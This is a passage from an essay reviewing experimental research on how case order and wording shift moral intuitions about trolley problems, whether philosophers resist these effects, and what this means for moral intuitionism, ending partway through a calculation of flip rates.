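The comparison between philosophers and other academics is more secure, but still imprecise. When the researchers looked at equal ratings, the order effect was slightly weaker in philosophers, and the uncertainty around that estimate ranged from no difference to a considerably weaker effect. The data are compatible with a modest benefit from training but hard to reconcile with near immunity.

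### The disease problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave everyone two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. On whichever problem they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described how many people would die, but only 32% did when it described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly wider for philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance.

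This result is striking because 62% of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects and 13% claimed expertise on them. Half had also just read an instruction to think about other ways of describing the case. Other kinds of professional training do not seem to help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this framing effect than college students. The philosophers' answers also did not differ noticeably from anyone else's on the separate question of whether it is always unreasonable to respond to the wording.

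### Do the shifts reach moral principles?

Even if philosophers' intuitions are no better than other people's, philosophers might use them better. Rini points out that they could recognize suspect intuitions and discard them before constructing a theory. Testing this requires looking at the general principles philosophers accept as well as their verdicts on cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked participants, after they had judged the cases, whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read a Switch-type case before a Push-type case said that it was, compared with 46% of those who had read them in the reverse order. The researchers proposed that people who read the Push-type case first more often judged the two cases alike, and then rejected the principle that would have distinguished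 them. Non-philosophers did not adjust their view of this principle in the same way. If this explanation is right, training made philosophers better at keeping their principles consistent with their verdicts, so a distortion in their verdicts also distorted their theory.

Rini cites a larger difference from the same study, in which about two-thirds of one group of philosophers supported the principle and under one-third of another did. But these groups differed in the order of the moral luck cases as well as the trolley cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the luck cases would affect a principle about means and side effects, so the comparison between 62% and 46% is the better test of their hypothesis.

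Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect again. Among philosophers, 59% of those who had read Switch first supported the principle, compared with 62% of those who had read Push or Drop first. The margin of error rules out a 16-point gap in the original direction. However, the later questionnaire left out the moral luck cases, put the disease and meltdown problems between the trolley cases and the question about principles, used Drop for half the participants, and enforced reflection for half. Only 66 philosophers had answered under conditions close to those of 2012 and did not know about the earlier research. Their support was 55% in one order group and 54% in the other, but a sample that small could easily miss a 16-point difference.

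The later study did find a shift in another principle. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop said that harming one person to help several is morally better when the harm is personal and face to face, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. A general view about face-to-face harm should hardly depend on which trolley case someone has just read. But this was one of several comparisons, and the evidence for the shift is moderate.

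It is therefore well established that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but much less clear that it affects their support for double effect. The stable figures of 59% and 62% also do not show that philosophers use their intuitions well. Among those who read Switch second, more than half gave both cases the same rating and 62% endorsed the principle, so at least a tenth must have done both, endorsing a distinction they had just declined to draw.

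### "You" and "Jim"

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used a case devised by Bernard Williams, in which a traveler comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. If the traveler kills one villager, the captain will free the rest. Some participants read a version in which the traveler was "you", and others read one in which he was "Jim". All said whether the traveler had a moral obligation to shoot.

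Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% said that Jim was. Among 62 philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim. Tobia and colleagues also gave 49 philosophers the version of Switch in which undergraduates had been more permissive towards "John" than towards "you". The philosophers again showed the reverse pattern, with 89% saying that "you" may turn the trolley and 64% saying that John may. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers are also subject to the bias, but in the opposite direction, and left the cause of the difference to further research. They acknowledged that philosophers, or ethicists in particular, might still be less prone to such effects overall.

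Any defender would find a reversal like this hard to explain, but unreliable results from small samples can also look like this. If the two groups who judged Switch were of similar size, the percentages correspond to about three people who said "you" may not turn the trolley and eight who said John may not. A larger study has since failed to find the effect in philosophers or in anyone else. In another experiment, from 2013, the smell of the disinfectant Lysol supposedly influenced philosophers' moral judgments. Horvath regards that finding as highly questionable too, because most priming effects of this kind have failed to replicate.

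### A test of five biases

In the larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann preregistered their plan and tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five scenarios, each built around a different bias from research on decision-making. One used the "saved" and "die" framings of the disease problem, and another contrasted oneself with somebody else. A third changed the wording of the question. In this scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is swimming between them. Participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other. The last two scenarios tested mental accounting, in which people treat equivalent costs differently depending on how they group them, and the decoy effect, in which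 an extra, inferior option changes the appeal of the others.

Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not significant. When each scenario was analyzed separately, only the disease framing had a significant effect on the philosophers, while laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark question. A more lenient test, which counted only shifts in the predicted direction, found effects in three scenarios for philosophers and four for laypeople. The contrast between oneself and another person made no difference to either group.

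Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers have a real advantage in some cases, especially the shark case. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ, so the two shifts need to be compared directly. When Schwitzgebel asked about this in the comments under their account of the study, Wiegmann replied that the philosophers' advantage would remain significant on the disease problem after a correction for testing several scenarios, but not on the shark case. He still expected the shark result to replicate. The advantage on the disease problem is puzzling because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign of one in a larger sample of philosophers. Differences in the scenarios or in the people recruited might explain the discrepancy, or it might be due to chance.

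Horvath describes two further studies with mixed results. In 2020, Horvath, Wiegmann and Karina Meyer gave people two versions of the Push dilemma, the usual one and one with four options besides pushing and doing nothing. The order of the versions had a highly significant effect on how ethicists judged the two original options, but no significant effect on laypeople's judgments. In 2019, Guido Löhr used Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant but illusory experiences. Philosophers answered different versions of it more consistently than laypeople, but 29% of them still contradicted themselves.

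### What is left of the defence

Philosophers could be as sensitive to framing as laypeople and still judge more accurately. Horvath notes that chess masters show some order effects when they solve chess problems, yet their judgments remain vastly better than an amateur's. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier base a version of the expertise defence on this possibility, arguing that philosophers' verdicts might deserve more weight because philosophers understand thought experiments better, even if irrelevant factors sway them just as much.

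Schindler and Saint-Germier compared philosophers and laypeople on six thought experiments from theoretical philosophy, and also tested skills such as recognizing which features of a case are relevant. Philosophers differed from laypeople in these skills, which Schindler and Saint-Germier count in favor of their proposal. Horvath emphasizes that the two groups' overall response patterns were similar, and that their verdicts differed significantly in only three of the six cases. None of the cases came from ethics, so for moral intuitions the proposal is still largely a hypothesis. It is also no reason to ignore order effects, which may sway even someone who understands a case perfectly.

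Other research makes it doubtful that better understanding leads to better verdicts. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* presents work by Eugen Fischer and colleagues in which professional philosophers used conceptual information better than psychology undergraduates did, but this did not make their judgments more stable. In Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, researchers who followed philosophy students suggest that most changes in the students' verdicts came from adopting their teachers' beliefs. Students have to learn the standard interpretation of a famous case, and may accept it without much thought. If so, agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of them may have taken the same verdict from their teachers.

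Some defenders respond that questionnaires leave out the part of philosophy in which training matters. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen argues that skill with thought experiments depends on considering them in their theoretical context, which an isolated story on a screen does not supply. Horvath is sympathetic to a different reply, from Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, that philosophers mostly argue for their verdicts rather than rest them on intuition. Where this is true, the experiments matter less. But Horvath accepts that some philosophers do rely on intuitions about cases, such as Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the ethics of harming and saving. Arguments also need premises, and the verdict on Switch is one of the premises in Thomson's argument from that case.

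The general claim that training protects philosophers' moral intuitions from framing has little support. Narrower claims are still defensible, but each needs its own evidence. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) recommends assessing such claims one by one and argues that at least one of these local defences succeeds. Horvath and Wiegmann also think that enough data might one day show that ethicists judge better than laypeople where a particular bias is concerned, in particular circumstances. They add that nobody can tell without empirical evidence which circumstances those are, so philosophers cannot assume that their own verdicts are protected.

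Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, reports that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers in July 2026 for a new comparison with non-philosophers. For now, we should allow for order effects about as much in a philosopher's verdict on Switch as in anyone else's. We may be justified in allowing somewhat less for framing effects when the only difference is whether a question mentions the people saved or the person killed, but the evidence for this is a single comparison that would not be significant under a stricter statistical test.

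## Why order and wording move judgments, and whether that can be reasonable

Whether an order effect counts against a moral intuition depends partly on what causes the effect. Push may upset people, so that they judge Switch more harshly than it deserves. Or it may make them notice something about Switch they had overlooked, in which case their later answer may be the better one. Any explanation also has to account for why people in the experiments judge Switch more harshly after Push, while judging Switch first hardly changes their view of Push.

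### Four explanations of the asymmetry

The emotional explanation draws on Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that quick emotional reactions lead people to condemn killing one person to save five, while slower deliberation leads them to accept it. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, describe how this could produce an order effect. Imagining the shove in Push causes a strong aversion, which lingers and makes turning the trolley seem worse too. People who start with Switch calmly compare five deaths with one, but they still feel the aversion when they reach Push.

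People may also want to treat similar cases alike. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) compared judgments of Switch and Drop made separately and side by side. When participants judged the cases side by side, they tended to reject the distinction that double effect draws and to favor acting in both cases or in neither. A wish for consistency explains why the two answers would converge, but not why Switch moves towards Push rather than the reverse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that emotion strengthens the verdict on Push, so people change their weaker verdict on Switch to match.

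Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and Joseph Spino proposed in 2013 that people revise their moral beliefs when they meet a counterexample. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports that most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". In the 2013 experiment, people who had just judged Push agreed with this less than people who had judged an unrelated case. That would explain the asymmetry. Approving of Switch fits the belief and gives people no reason to revise it, so those who start with Switch reach Push with the belief unchanged. Condemning Push contradicts the belief, so people who start with Push reach Switch less convinced that saving the most lives is what matters.

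*Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) gives the most detailed account, which concerns how people picture the chain of causes. In Switch, turning the trolley has two separate effects: it saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side track. People can focus on one effect and not the other, and by default most focus on the saving. In Push, the shove saves people only by killing someone, so nobody can trace how it saves them without also considering the killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing in which most people see four prongs, but see three if they have looked at an unambiguous drawing first.

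On this account, the first case changes the judgment of the second if people normally judge the two cases differently and the path they focus on in the first also exists on its own in the second. Both conditions hold when Push comes first, because people focus on the path from the action to the death, which also exists on its own in Switch. When Switch comes first, they focus on the path from the action to the rescue, which does not exist on its own in Push.

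### Experiments that separate the explanations

If lingering emotion were enough to cause the order effect, any sufficiently upsetting story should make people judge Switch more harshly. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann and Okan (2012) gave some participants a story about incest between siblings and others a newspaper report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in an online game. Neither story affected ratings of Switch, whereas average agreement with turning the trolley, on a six-point scale, was 4.0 when Switch was presented on its own and 3.3 when it came after Push.

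A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that disgust at incest is not the same as aversion to violence. A later experiment in the same paper deals with this objection better. Some participants first read a version of Push in which shoving the man off the bridge would save nobody. That act is at least as violent as the usual one and has no benefit, yet the average rating for Switch afterwards was 4.3, compared with 4.4 when people judged Switch alone. Versions of Push in which the shove would save three or a hundred people did lower the average. Apparently the first case lowers ratings of Switch only if it involves killing someone to save others.

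The emotion would also have to last for hours. Horne, Powell and Hummel asked people about the case of a surgeon who can kill one patient and use the organs to save five, and then had them rate the statement about saving the most lives. Agreement was lower than in a control group (d = 0.79), and it was still lower about six hours later (d = 0.59). In a second experiment, some participants rated the statement only after the delay. If we picked at random one of them who had read the surgeon case and one who had not, the one who had not would agree with the statement more strongly about 67% of the time. Revulsion at a story probably does not last that long, and these participants had no earlier rating to be consistent with.

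These experiments have two weaknesses. Only about a third of the participants returned for the second part, though those who dropped out had earlier given ratings similar to those of the people who returned. The experiments also measured agreement with a principle rather than judgments about Switch. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. If so, the surgeon case may have shown them what the principle implied without changing their moral outlook.

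Wiegmann and Waldmann tested their own account with a new case, PosPush. Three people stand on a track, and one person stands further along it. If nobody acts, the train will hit the three, whose bodies will stop it. The agent can push the three out of the way, but the train will then run on and kill the one. As in Push, there is only one causal path, but here the rescue comes first and the death follows from it. The table shows the average ratings from four of their experiments, on a scale from 1 (the agent should certainly not act) to 6 (the agent certainly should).

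| Case, and the case paired with it | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, paired with Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push, paired with Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch, paired with PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush, paired with Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| PosPush, paired with Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Push, paired with PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Switch with 1,000 people to save, paired with Push with 1,000 | 4.94 | 3.66 |
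| Push with 1,000 people to save, paired with Switch with 1,000 | 3.08 | 3.37 |

The pairing of Push with PosPush is the most informative. People normally approve of PosPush about as much as of Switch, and in all three cases one person dies so that others live. If Push lowers approval of Switch through emotion, consistency or a weaker belief in saving the most lives, it should presumably lower approval of PosPush too. But approval of PosPush did not fall, and the sample was large enough that a fall even half the size of the one in Switch is unlikely. The causal account predicts this result, because the path to the death in PosPush includes the rescue, so people cannot focus on that path without also considering the rescue. Defenders of the other accounts can still say that people see an obvious difference between pushing someone to safety and pushing someone to their death.

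The cases with 1,000 lives at stake tested whether people's confidence explains the asymmetry. Ratings of Push are usually near the bottom of the scale, which might mean that people are too sure of their answer to change it. With 1,000 people to save, ratings of Push moved closer to the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch closer to the top. If confidence explained the asymmetry, Push should then have shifted more and Switch less, but the asymmetry remained as strong as before. However, an average near the middle does not show that individuals were unsure, since some may have been firmly in favor and others firmly against.

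The effect also appeared outside the trolley cases, in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. When the death was a side effect of the rescue, ratings fell from 3.87 for cases judged first to 3.33 for cases judged second, but when it was a means to the rescue, they stayed almost the same (2.60 first, 2.69 second). This happened even when the two cases came from different stories, which suggests that the effect does not require the cases to be superficially alike.

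In a final experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to rate the action from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push. This fits their account, but people may have rated the act closer to killing because they already disapproved of it.

### Results that the causal account does not predict

The version of Push that saves nobody is a problem for the causal account. People surely focus on the killing in that case, the path from the action to the death exists on its own in Switch, and people judge the two cases very differently. Both conditions for an order effect therefore seem to hold, but Wiegmann and Okan found none. Wiegmann and Waldmann limit their theory to dilemmas, so they could exclude a case in which killing has no benefit, but then the theory does not explain why the benefit matters. The belief-updating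 account explains this, because condemning a pointless killing is compatible with believing that one should save the most lives and so gives nobody a reason to revise that belief.

Mihailov and colleagues replaced the shove with a remotely operated trapdoor, which should arouse less emotion. Order still had a statistically significant effect on the gap between judgments of the trapdoor case and Switch, although neither case shifted significantly when analyzed separately. They count this against the emotional explanation. But the effect was weaker than with a shove, as that explanation would predict. The causal account also predicts a weaker effect, because people judge the trapdoor case and Switch more alike to begin with.

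Mihailov and colleagues then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a lever diverts a toy train from five cups towards one. In the other, someone throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from breaking the rest. The causal paths match those in Switch and Push, so the causal account predicts the usual asymmetry. But when 311 participants rated whether the agent should act, both ratings shifted. Diverting the train seemed less acceptable when it came after the cup-throwing case (d = 0.45), and throwing the cup seemed more acceptable when it came after the train case (d = 0.27). Order had no effect when different participants rated whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking cups. Mihailov and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the two-way shift. It might occur because people want their verdicts to be consistent and hold neither one firmly, but nobody has tested this.

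Wiegmann and colleagues had earlier suggested that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Judging Push would therefore bring to mind a rule such as "do not kill", while approving of Switch would bring no rule to mind. Wiegmann and Okan asked 36 students to justify their answer to Switch before judging the other cases, and this made no difference to their later answers. Starting with an easy case meant to suggest the principle of saving the greater number also had no effect. These samples were small, and a principle against killing may carry more weight than a principle in favor of saving.

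In another of Wiegmann and Okan's experiments, people who only read Push judged Switch about as harshly as people who had also judged Push. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to look consistent with an earlier answer, although those who only read Push may have judged it silently. The surgeon case also lowered ratings of Switch, though less than Push did.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, dispute Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's claim that the natural explanation of order effects is that people are reasoning their way to consistent views. They argue that there are several rival explanations and that Kumar and Campbell provide no direct evidence for theirs. They also point out that the shift in one of the studies Kumar and Campbell cite was only half a point on a seven-point scale, which is small for a genuine change of moral conviction.

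Lingering emotion alone explains these results least well. The causal account best explains the PosPush results, and belief updating best explains the results for the pointless killing, so more than one process may be at work. Which process is at work matters for the reliability of intuitions, because if people are updating their beliefs, they may be learning something from the earlier case.

### The defence that people are learning

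Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that experimenters have confused two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, people answer one question after seeing a first case and another after seeing a second, and their later answer may differ because they learned something from the first case. A genuine ordering effect is a difference between the answers of two groups who received the same information in different orders and answered only after seeing all of it.

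They then pose a dilemma for anyone who argues that order effects make intuitions unreliable. If the argument is about updating effects, there is plenty of evidence for them, but they don't always indicate unreliability. If it is about genuine ordering effects, there is much less evidence that moral intuitions show them. Perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning are also sensitive to order, so the argument would imply that they are unreliable too.

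Bayes' rule supports the first part of this argument. Suppose someone starts with no opinion on whether turning the trolley in Switch is wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. When they consider Switch, turning the trolley seems fine. This impression is a quarter as likely if the act is wrong as if it is right, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Push seems wrong to them, and they take this as a sign that killing one to save several is wrong more generally, with a likelihood ratio of 3. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that the second ratio does not depend on the first impression.

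| Order | Odds that turning the trolley is wrong, after the first case | Odds after both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, then Push | 1 to 4 (credence 0.20) | 3 to 4 (credence 0.43) |
| Push, then Switch | 3 to 1 (credence 0.75) | 3 to 4 (credence 0.43) |

In either order, this person ends with a credence of 0.43 that turning the trolley is wrong. But if they see Switch first, they judge it when their credence is only 0.20, whereas if they see Push first, their credence has already reached 0.43 by the time they judge Switch. An experimenter who gave two such people the cases in different orders would record an order effect, even though both had reasoned perfectly.

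The agreement at the end does not depend on the simplifying assumption. For any two pieces of evidence A and B, and with the odds again being those that the act is wrong:

odds after both = odds before × P(A and B if the act is wrong) / P(A and B if it is right)

The order of two pieces of evidence makes no difference if a person conditions on both, because "A and B" describes the same evidence as "B and A". But studies usually compare people who judge Switch first with people who judge it after Push. Only the second group has already considered Push when judging Switch, so the two groups have different evidence, and a difference in their judgments does not by itself show irrationality.

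Updating could also produce the asymmetry, but only if people start out nearly certain that pushing is wrong. If Push is evidence about Switch because the cases are similar, Switch is also evidence about Push, and people who see Switch first should become somewhat more lenient about Push. Near-certainty would keep that shift small. For example, if the odds that pushing is wrong are 30 to 1 and approving of Switch cuts them to 10 to 1, credence that pushing is wrong falls only from 0.97 to 0.91. O'Hara and colleagues found a small shift of this kind. But many participants in these experiments approve of pushing or choose ratings near the middle of the scale, so it is not clear that enough of them are nearly certain.

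Several other results fit the learning explanation. Considering a pointless killing first, which tells people nothing about trading one life for others, doesn't change their ratings of Switch. Reading about Push without judging it is enough to lower ratings of Switch, as we would expect if people learn from the case itself. But their response to an earlier case can still be unreasonable. They may overestimate how similar two cases are, or mistake a reaction to physical contact for an insight about killing.

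### Fairer tests of the defence

Researchers can test whether people are learning from the cases by showing everyone both and then asking about both again. If they are learning, the groups that saw the cases in different orders should end up giving similar answers, but if the first case distorts their view of the second in a way that further information does not correct, the groups should still differ.

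The closest evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who asked participants about moral principles after they had judged all the cases. Horne and Livengood accept that if the order of the cases changed these answers, that would be a genuine ordering effect. Philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect varied with the order of the cases in the 2012 study but not in the 2015 study, so this evidence is weak.

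Order effects on philosophers' verdicts are harder to explain as learning. A philosopher who has taught Switch and Push for years already has whatever evidence the two cases provide. Reading Push again gives them no new evidence, so it should not change their credence about Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that familiarity with the trolley problem reduced the order effect. A questionnaire may still remind a philosopher of a consideration they had been neglecting. But in that case they were giving too little weight to something they already knew, so at least one of the two orders leads to an answer that does not reflect all their evidence.

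People's moral judgments can also change when they haven't obviously learned anything. Rehren (2020) measured the stability of several kinds of moral judgment over time, including judgments about sacrificing one person for others, and found changes that reasons could not easily explain. This makes it risky to assume that a person who changes their answer has learned something, though it does not show that order effects have the same cause as the changes Rehren found.

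### Does the argument prove too much?

Horne and Livengood's second objection is that if genuine ordering effects made a source of belief untrustworthy, we would have to distrust our senses. When people compare the length of two sounds, for example, the order can affect which seems longer. This is a good reply to the claim that any sensitivity to order makes a judgment worthless.

The comparison with perception is less effective against a graded conclusion. We can trust people to distinguish a one-second sound from a ten-second one and still doubt their judgment when the lengths are almost equal. We can also measure their error with a clock, but we have no such check on moral verdicts. The comparison suggests asking how large and how common the effects are, and how much independent support a verdict has.

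### Uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule in its ordinary form assumes that a person becomes certain of the evidence, but people are sometimes left unsure whether pushing the hiker is wrong. If they treat that moral claim itself as their evidence *e*, they need a rule for evidence they only partly believe. Horne and Livengood give the simplest form of the standard one, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed:

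new credence in *p* = (old credence in *p* given *e*) × (new credence in *e*) + (old credence in *p* given not-*e*) × (new credence in not-*e*)

The result can depend on order because the rule's input is the person's credence in *e* after each experience, and each new input replaces the one before. Suppose someone's credence in double effect is 0.6 given that pushing is wrong, and 0.1 given that it is not. One telling of Push leaves them with a credence of 0.8 that pushing is wrong, and another, which dwells on the five people, leaves them with 0.4. Their credence in double effect ends at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 if they hear the second telling last, and at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5 if they hear the first telling last.

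This gives little support to the learning defence. The rule does not determine what credence in *e* an experience should produce, and the credence that the second telling should produce depends on what the person has already heard. If each telling instead multiplies the odds on *e* by a fixed likelihood ratio, the final odds are the same in either order.

### Wording as information

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with reference points. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average result, but prefer such a gamble to a sure loss. "200 people will be saved" makes the outcome look like a gain compared with everyone dying, while "400 people will die" makes the same outcome look like a loss compared with everyone living. If this is right, the wording changes people's choices without giving them any reason to choose differently.

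The psychologist David Mandel disputes this. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". The gamble saves 200 people on average. On Mandel's reading, the safe program in the first version saves 200 or more, so it is at least as good as the gamble on average. In the second version it saves 200 or fewer, so it is no better. Someone who reads the numbers this way can sensibly choose the safe program under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

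One of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results is hard to reconcile with this reading. Their participants answered two problems of this type, one with each wording, and their choices split more evenly on the second than on the first. If people were responding only to the outcomes predicted in each text, an earlier problem about a different danger should not have affected their second choice. The second wording seems to have pulled people one way while their earlier answer pulled them back. Mandel could reply that the first problem taught people to read the numbers as exact. That would explain the weaker effect, but not why the meaning of "at least 200" would depend on having read another problem.

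Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue more broadly that two logically equivalent descriptions can reveal different things about the speaker. Somebody who calls a glass half empty probably saw it when it was full, and a listener can reasonably infer this. Similarly, a reader of Switch might suspect that an author who writes "kill the one" disapproves of turning the trolley, while an author who writes "save the five" approves. If the reader is unsure, the author's opinion may be some evidence about what is right.

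In an experiment, however, researchers assign the wording at random, so it does not reveal anyone's opinion about the case. A participant who infers an opinion from it has reasoned sensibly from a misleading clue. Philosophers who write their own thought experiments also learn nothing from the wording, since they chose it. Mandel's argument does not help here because Switch states both how many people will live and how many will die, so readers would not naturally take either number to mean "at least". The argument that frames carry information is therefore much stronger for the disease problem than for the moral cases that philosophers use.

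Even a reasonable shift affects how we should count verdicts as evidence. If someone condemns Switch because they have just condemned Push, they have inferred the second verdict from the first, so it is not an intuition in the strict sense. Treating it as independent evidence against consequentialism would count their reaction to Push twice.

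## What a shift between groups says about the chance of error

In 2008 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that, because of framing effects, many moral intuitions are unjustified unless people can support them with other beliefs. His argument depends on how often intuitions are false, which the experiments do not measure. They usually measure the difference between the answers of two groups given different frames. To estimate the chance of error from that difference, we need to estimate how many people would have answered differently under the other frame, and then how many of their answers are wrong.

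### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The argument is aimed at moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else they believe. Intuitionists disagree about where this justification comes from. For William Tolhurst, it is enough that a belief strikes us as true and we have no reason to think it false. Russ Shafer-Landau requires that a reliable process produced the belief, and Robert Audi that it follows a certain kind of reflection. Demaree-Cotton, who accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion, notes that it would undermine all three versions. It runs roughly as follows:

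1. If someone forms a moral intuition in circumstances that make it unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuition is unjustified unless they can support it by inference.
2. If framing effects influence an intuition in some circumstances, the intuition is unreliable there.
3. Framing effects influence our intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are unjustified without support by inference.

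Premise 1 is plausible outside ethics. Someone who knows that street lamps distort colors needs more than a glance to be justified in believing that a coat under one is green. Premise 2 relies on the fact that describing an act differently does not change whether it is right or wrong. If a person would condemn the act under one description and approve of it under another, at least one of those verdicts is false. The experiments are the evidence for premise 3. Premise 4 is included for philosophers who think that unreliability undermines a belief only if the believer knows about it or should know.

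Sinnott-Armstrong extends the conclusion beyond trolley cases to moral intuitions in general. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Framing Effects*, he says the evidence makes it reasonable to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions as a whole. He says people should then apply that probability to any particular intuition until they have a special reason to place it in a safer class.

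Shafer-Landau replied with an intuition that seems very safe, his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. He insists that no change of wording or context would alter it. Demaree-Cotton finds some support for him in research on framing outside ethics, where the effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes on the subject, are personally involved in it, or are judging something extreme. Most experiments on moral framing use strange dilemmas that have none of these features.

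Sinnott-Armstrong can accept that Shafer-Landau's belief is safe and still say that we know it is safe only because we have a special reason, so the belief depends on inference. Demaree-Cotton answers that ruling out an objection to a belief is different from supplying a premise for it. This seems right, because someone who checks that a clock is working still learns the time by looking at the clock, and could not have worked out the time from the fact that the clock works.

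### How often a frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton's main objection is to premise 2. Our eyesight is imperfect too, and few philosophers conclude that we are never justified in believing what we see. If a change of wording altered one verdict in ten thousand, it would be absurd to call the other 9,999 unreliable. In her view, we should ask how likely it is that a frame *determined* a verdict, meaning that the person would have reached an incompatible verdict if the frame alone had been different.

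She defines this by what a moral judgment commits a person to. Someone who says that turning the trolley is wrong is committed to saying the same about the same case told in a Scottish accent, because the accent plainly makes no moral difference. Likewise, someone who condemns turning the trolley under "kill" wording is committed to condemning it under "save" wording. If they would have approved of it under "save" wording, they would have contradicted that commitment.

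Demaree-Cotton uses the gap between groups to estimate how often the frame determines a person's verdict. Suppose 90% of people call an act right under frame A and only 20% do under frame B. She infers that 70 in every 100 people would have given the opposite answer under the other frame, and that the other 30 would have answered the same way under both. So on her account, the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict is 70%.

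The chance also depends on their answer. Among those who say "right" under frame A, it is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Among those who say "wrong" under frame B, it is 70 out of 80, or 88%. For everyone else it is zero. Demaree-Cotton uses the average of 70% because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they have seen or which answer it favors.

Demaree-Cotton applied this method to 30 published framing effects, 26 of which were order effects. On average, 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other frame, with individual effects ranging from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if the believer should assign it a probability of error as high as 0.45. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80% is probably good enough for some initial justification, and that Sinnott-Armstrong now has to explain why it isn't.

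Her average leaves out results in which the researchers found no effect, so it may exaggerate the influence of framing. But many of the judgments were comparisons, such as whether an act is worse than an omission. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) suspects that order affects comparisons less than it affects how strongly people feel about a single case.

It is also unclear how much reliability is enough. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, argue that this depends on what is at stake, and that mistaken moral judgments can break up families and societies. Joshua May, a philosopher who defends ordinary moral beliefs, considers the effects too small to matter much. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, by Victor Kumar and May (2019), poses a dilemma for sweeping attempts to discredit moral beliefs. Either the suspect influence is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it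 is one but does not make them unjustified. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, by McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), disputes May's estimates of the size of framing effects and argues that the effects would be a problem even if his estimates were right.

### What two percentages leave open

McDonald and colleagues reject both Demaree-Cotton's calculation and her conclusion. They argue that a 20-point gap between two groups does not show that a randomly chosen person has an 80% chance of answering the same way under both frames. The gap also does not show how susceptibility to framing varies between people and between kinds of intuition.

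They are right about the calculation, and some arithmetic shows how far the true figure could be from hers. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of people who say yes under the first and second frames. Each person would say yes under both frames, only the first, only the second, or neither. The flip rate is the share of people who would say yes under only one frame.

If *y* is the share who would say yes under both frames, then *a* − *y* would say yes only under the first and *b* − *y* only under the second. Adding these gives:

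flip rate = *a* + *b* − 2*y*

An experiment that shows each person only one frame measures *a* and *b* but not *y*. Since *y* cannot be larger than either *a* or *b*, the flip rate is at least |*a* − *b*|. *y* also cannot be less than 0, or less than *a* + *b* − 1, because the four groups must add up to everyone. The flip rate is therefore at most *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller.

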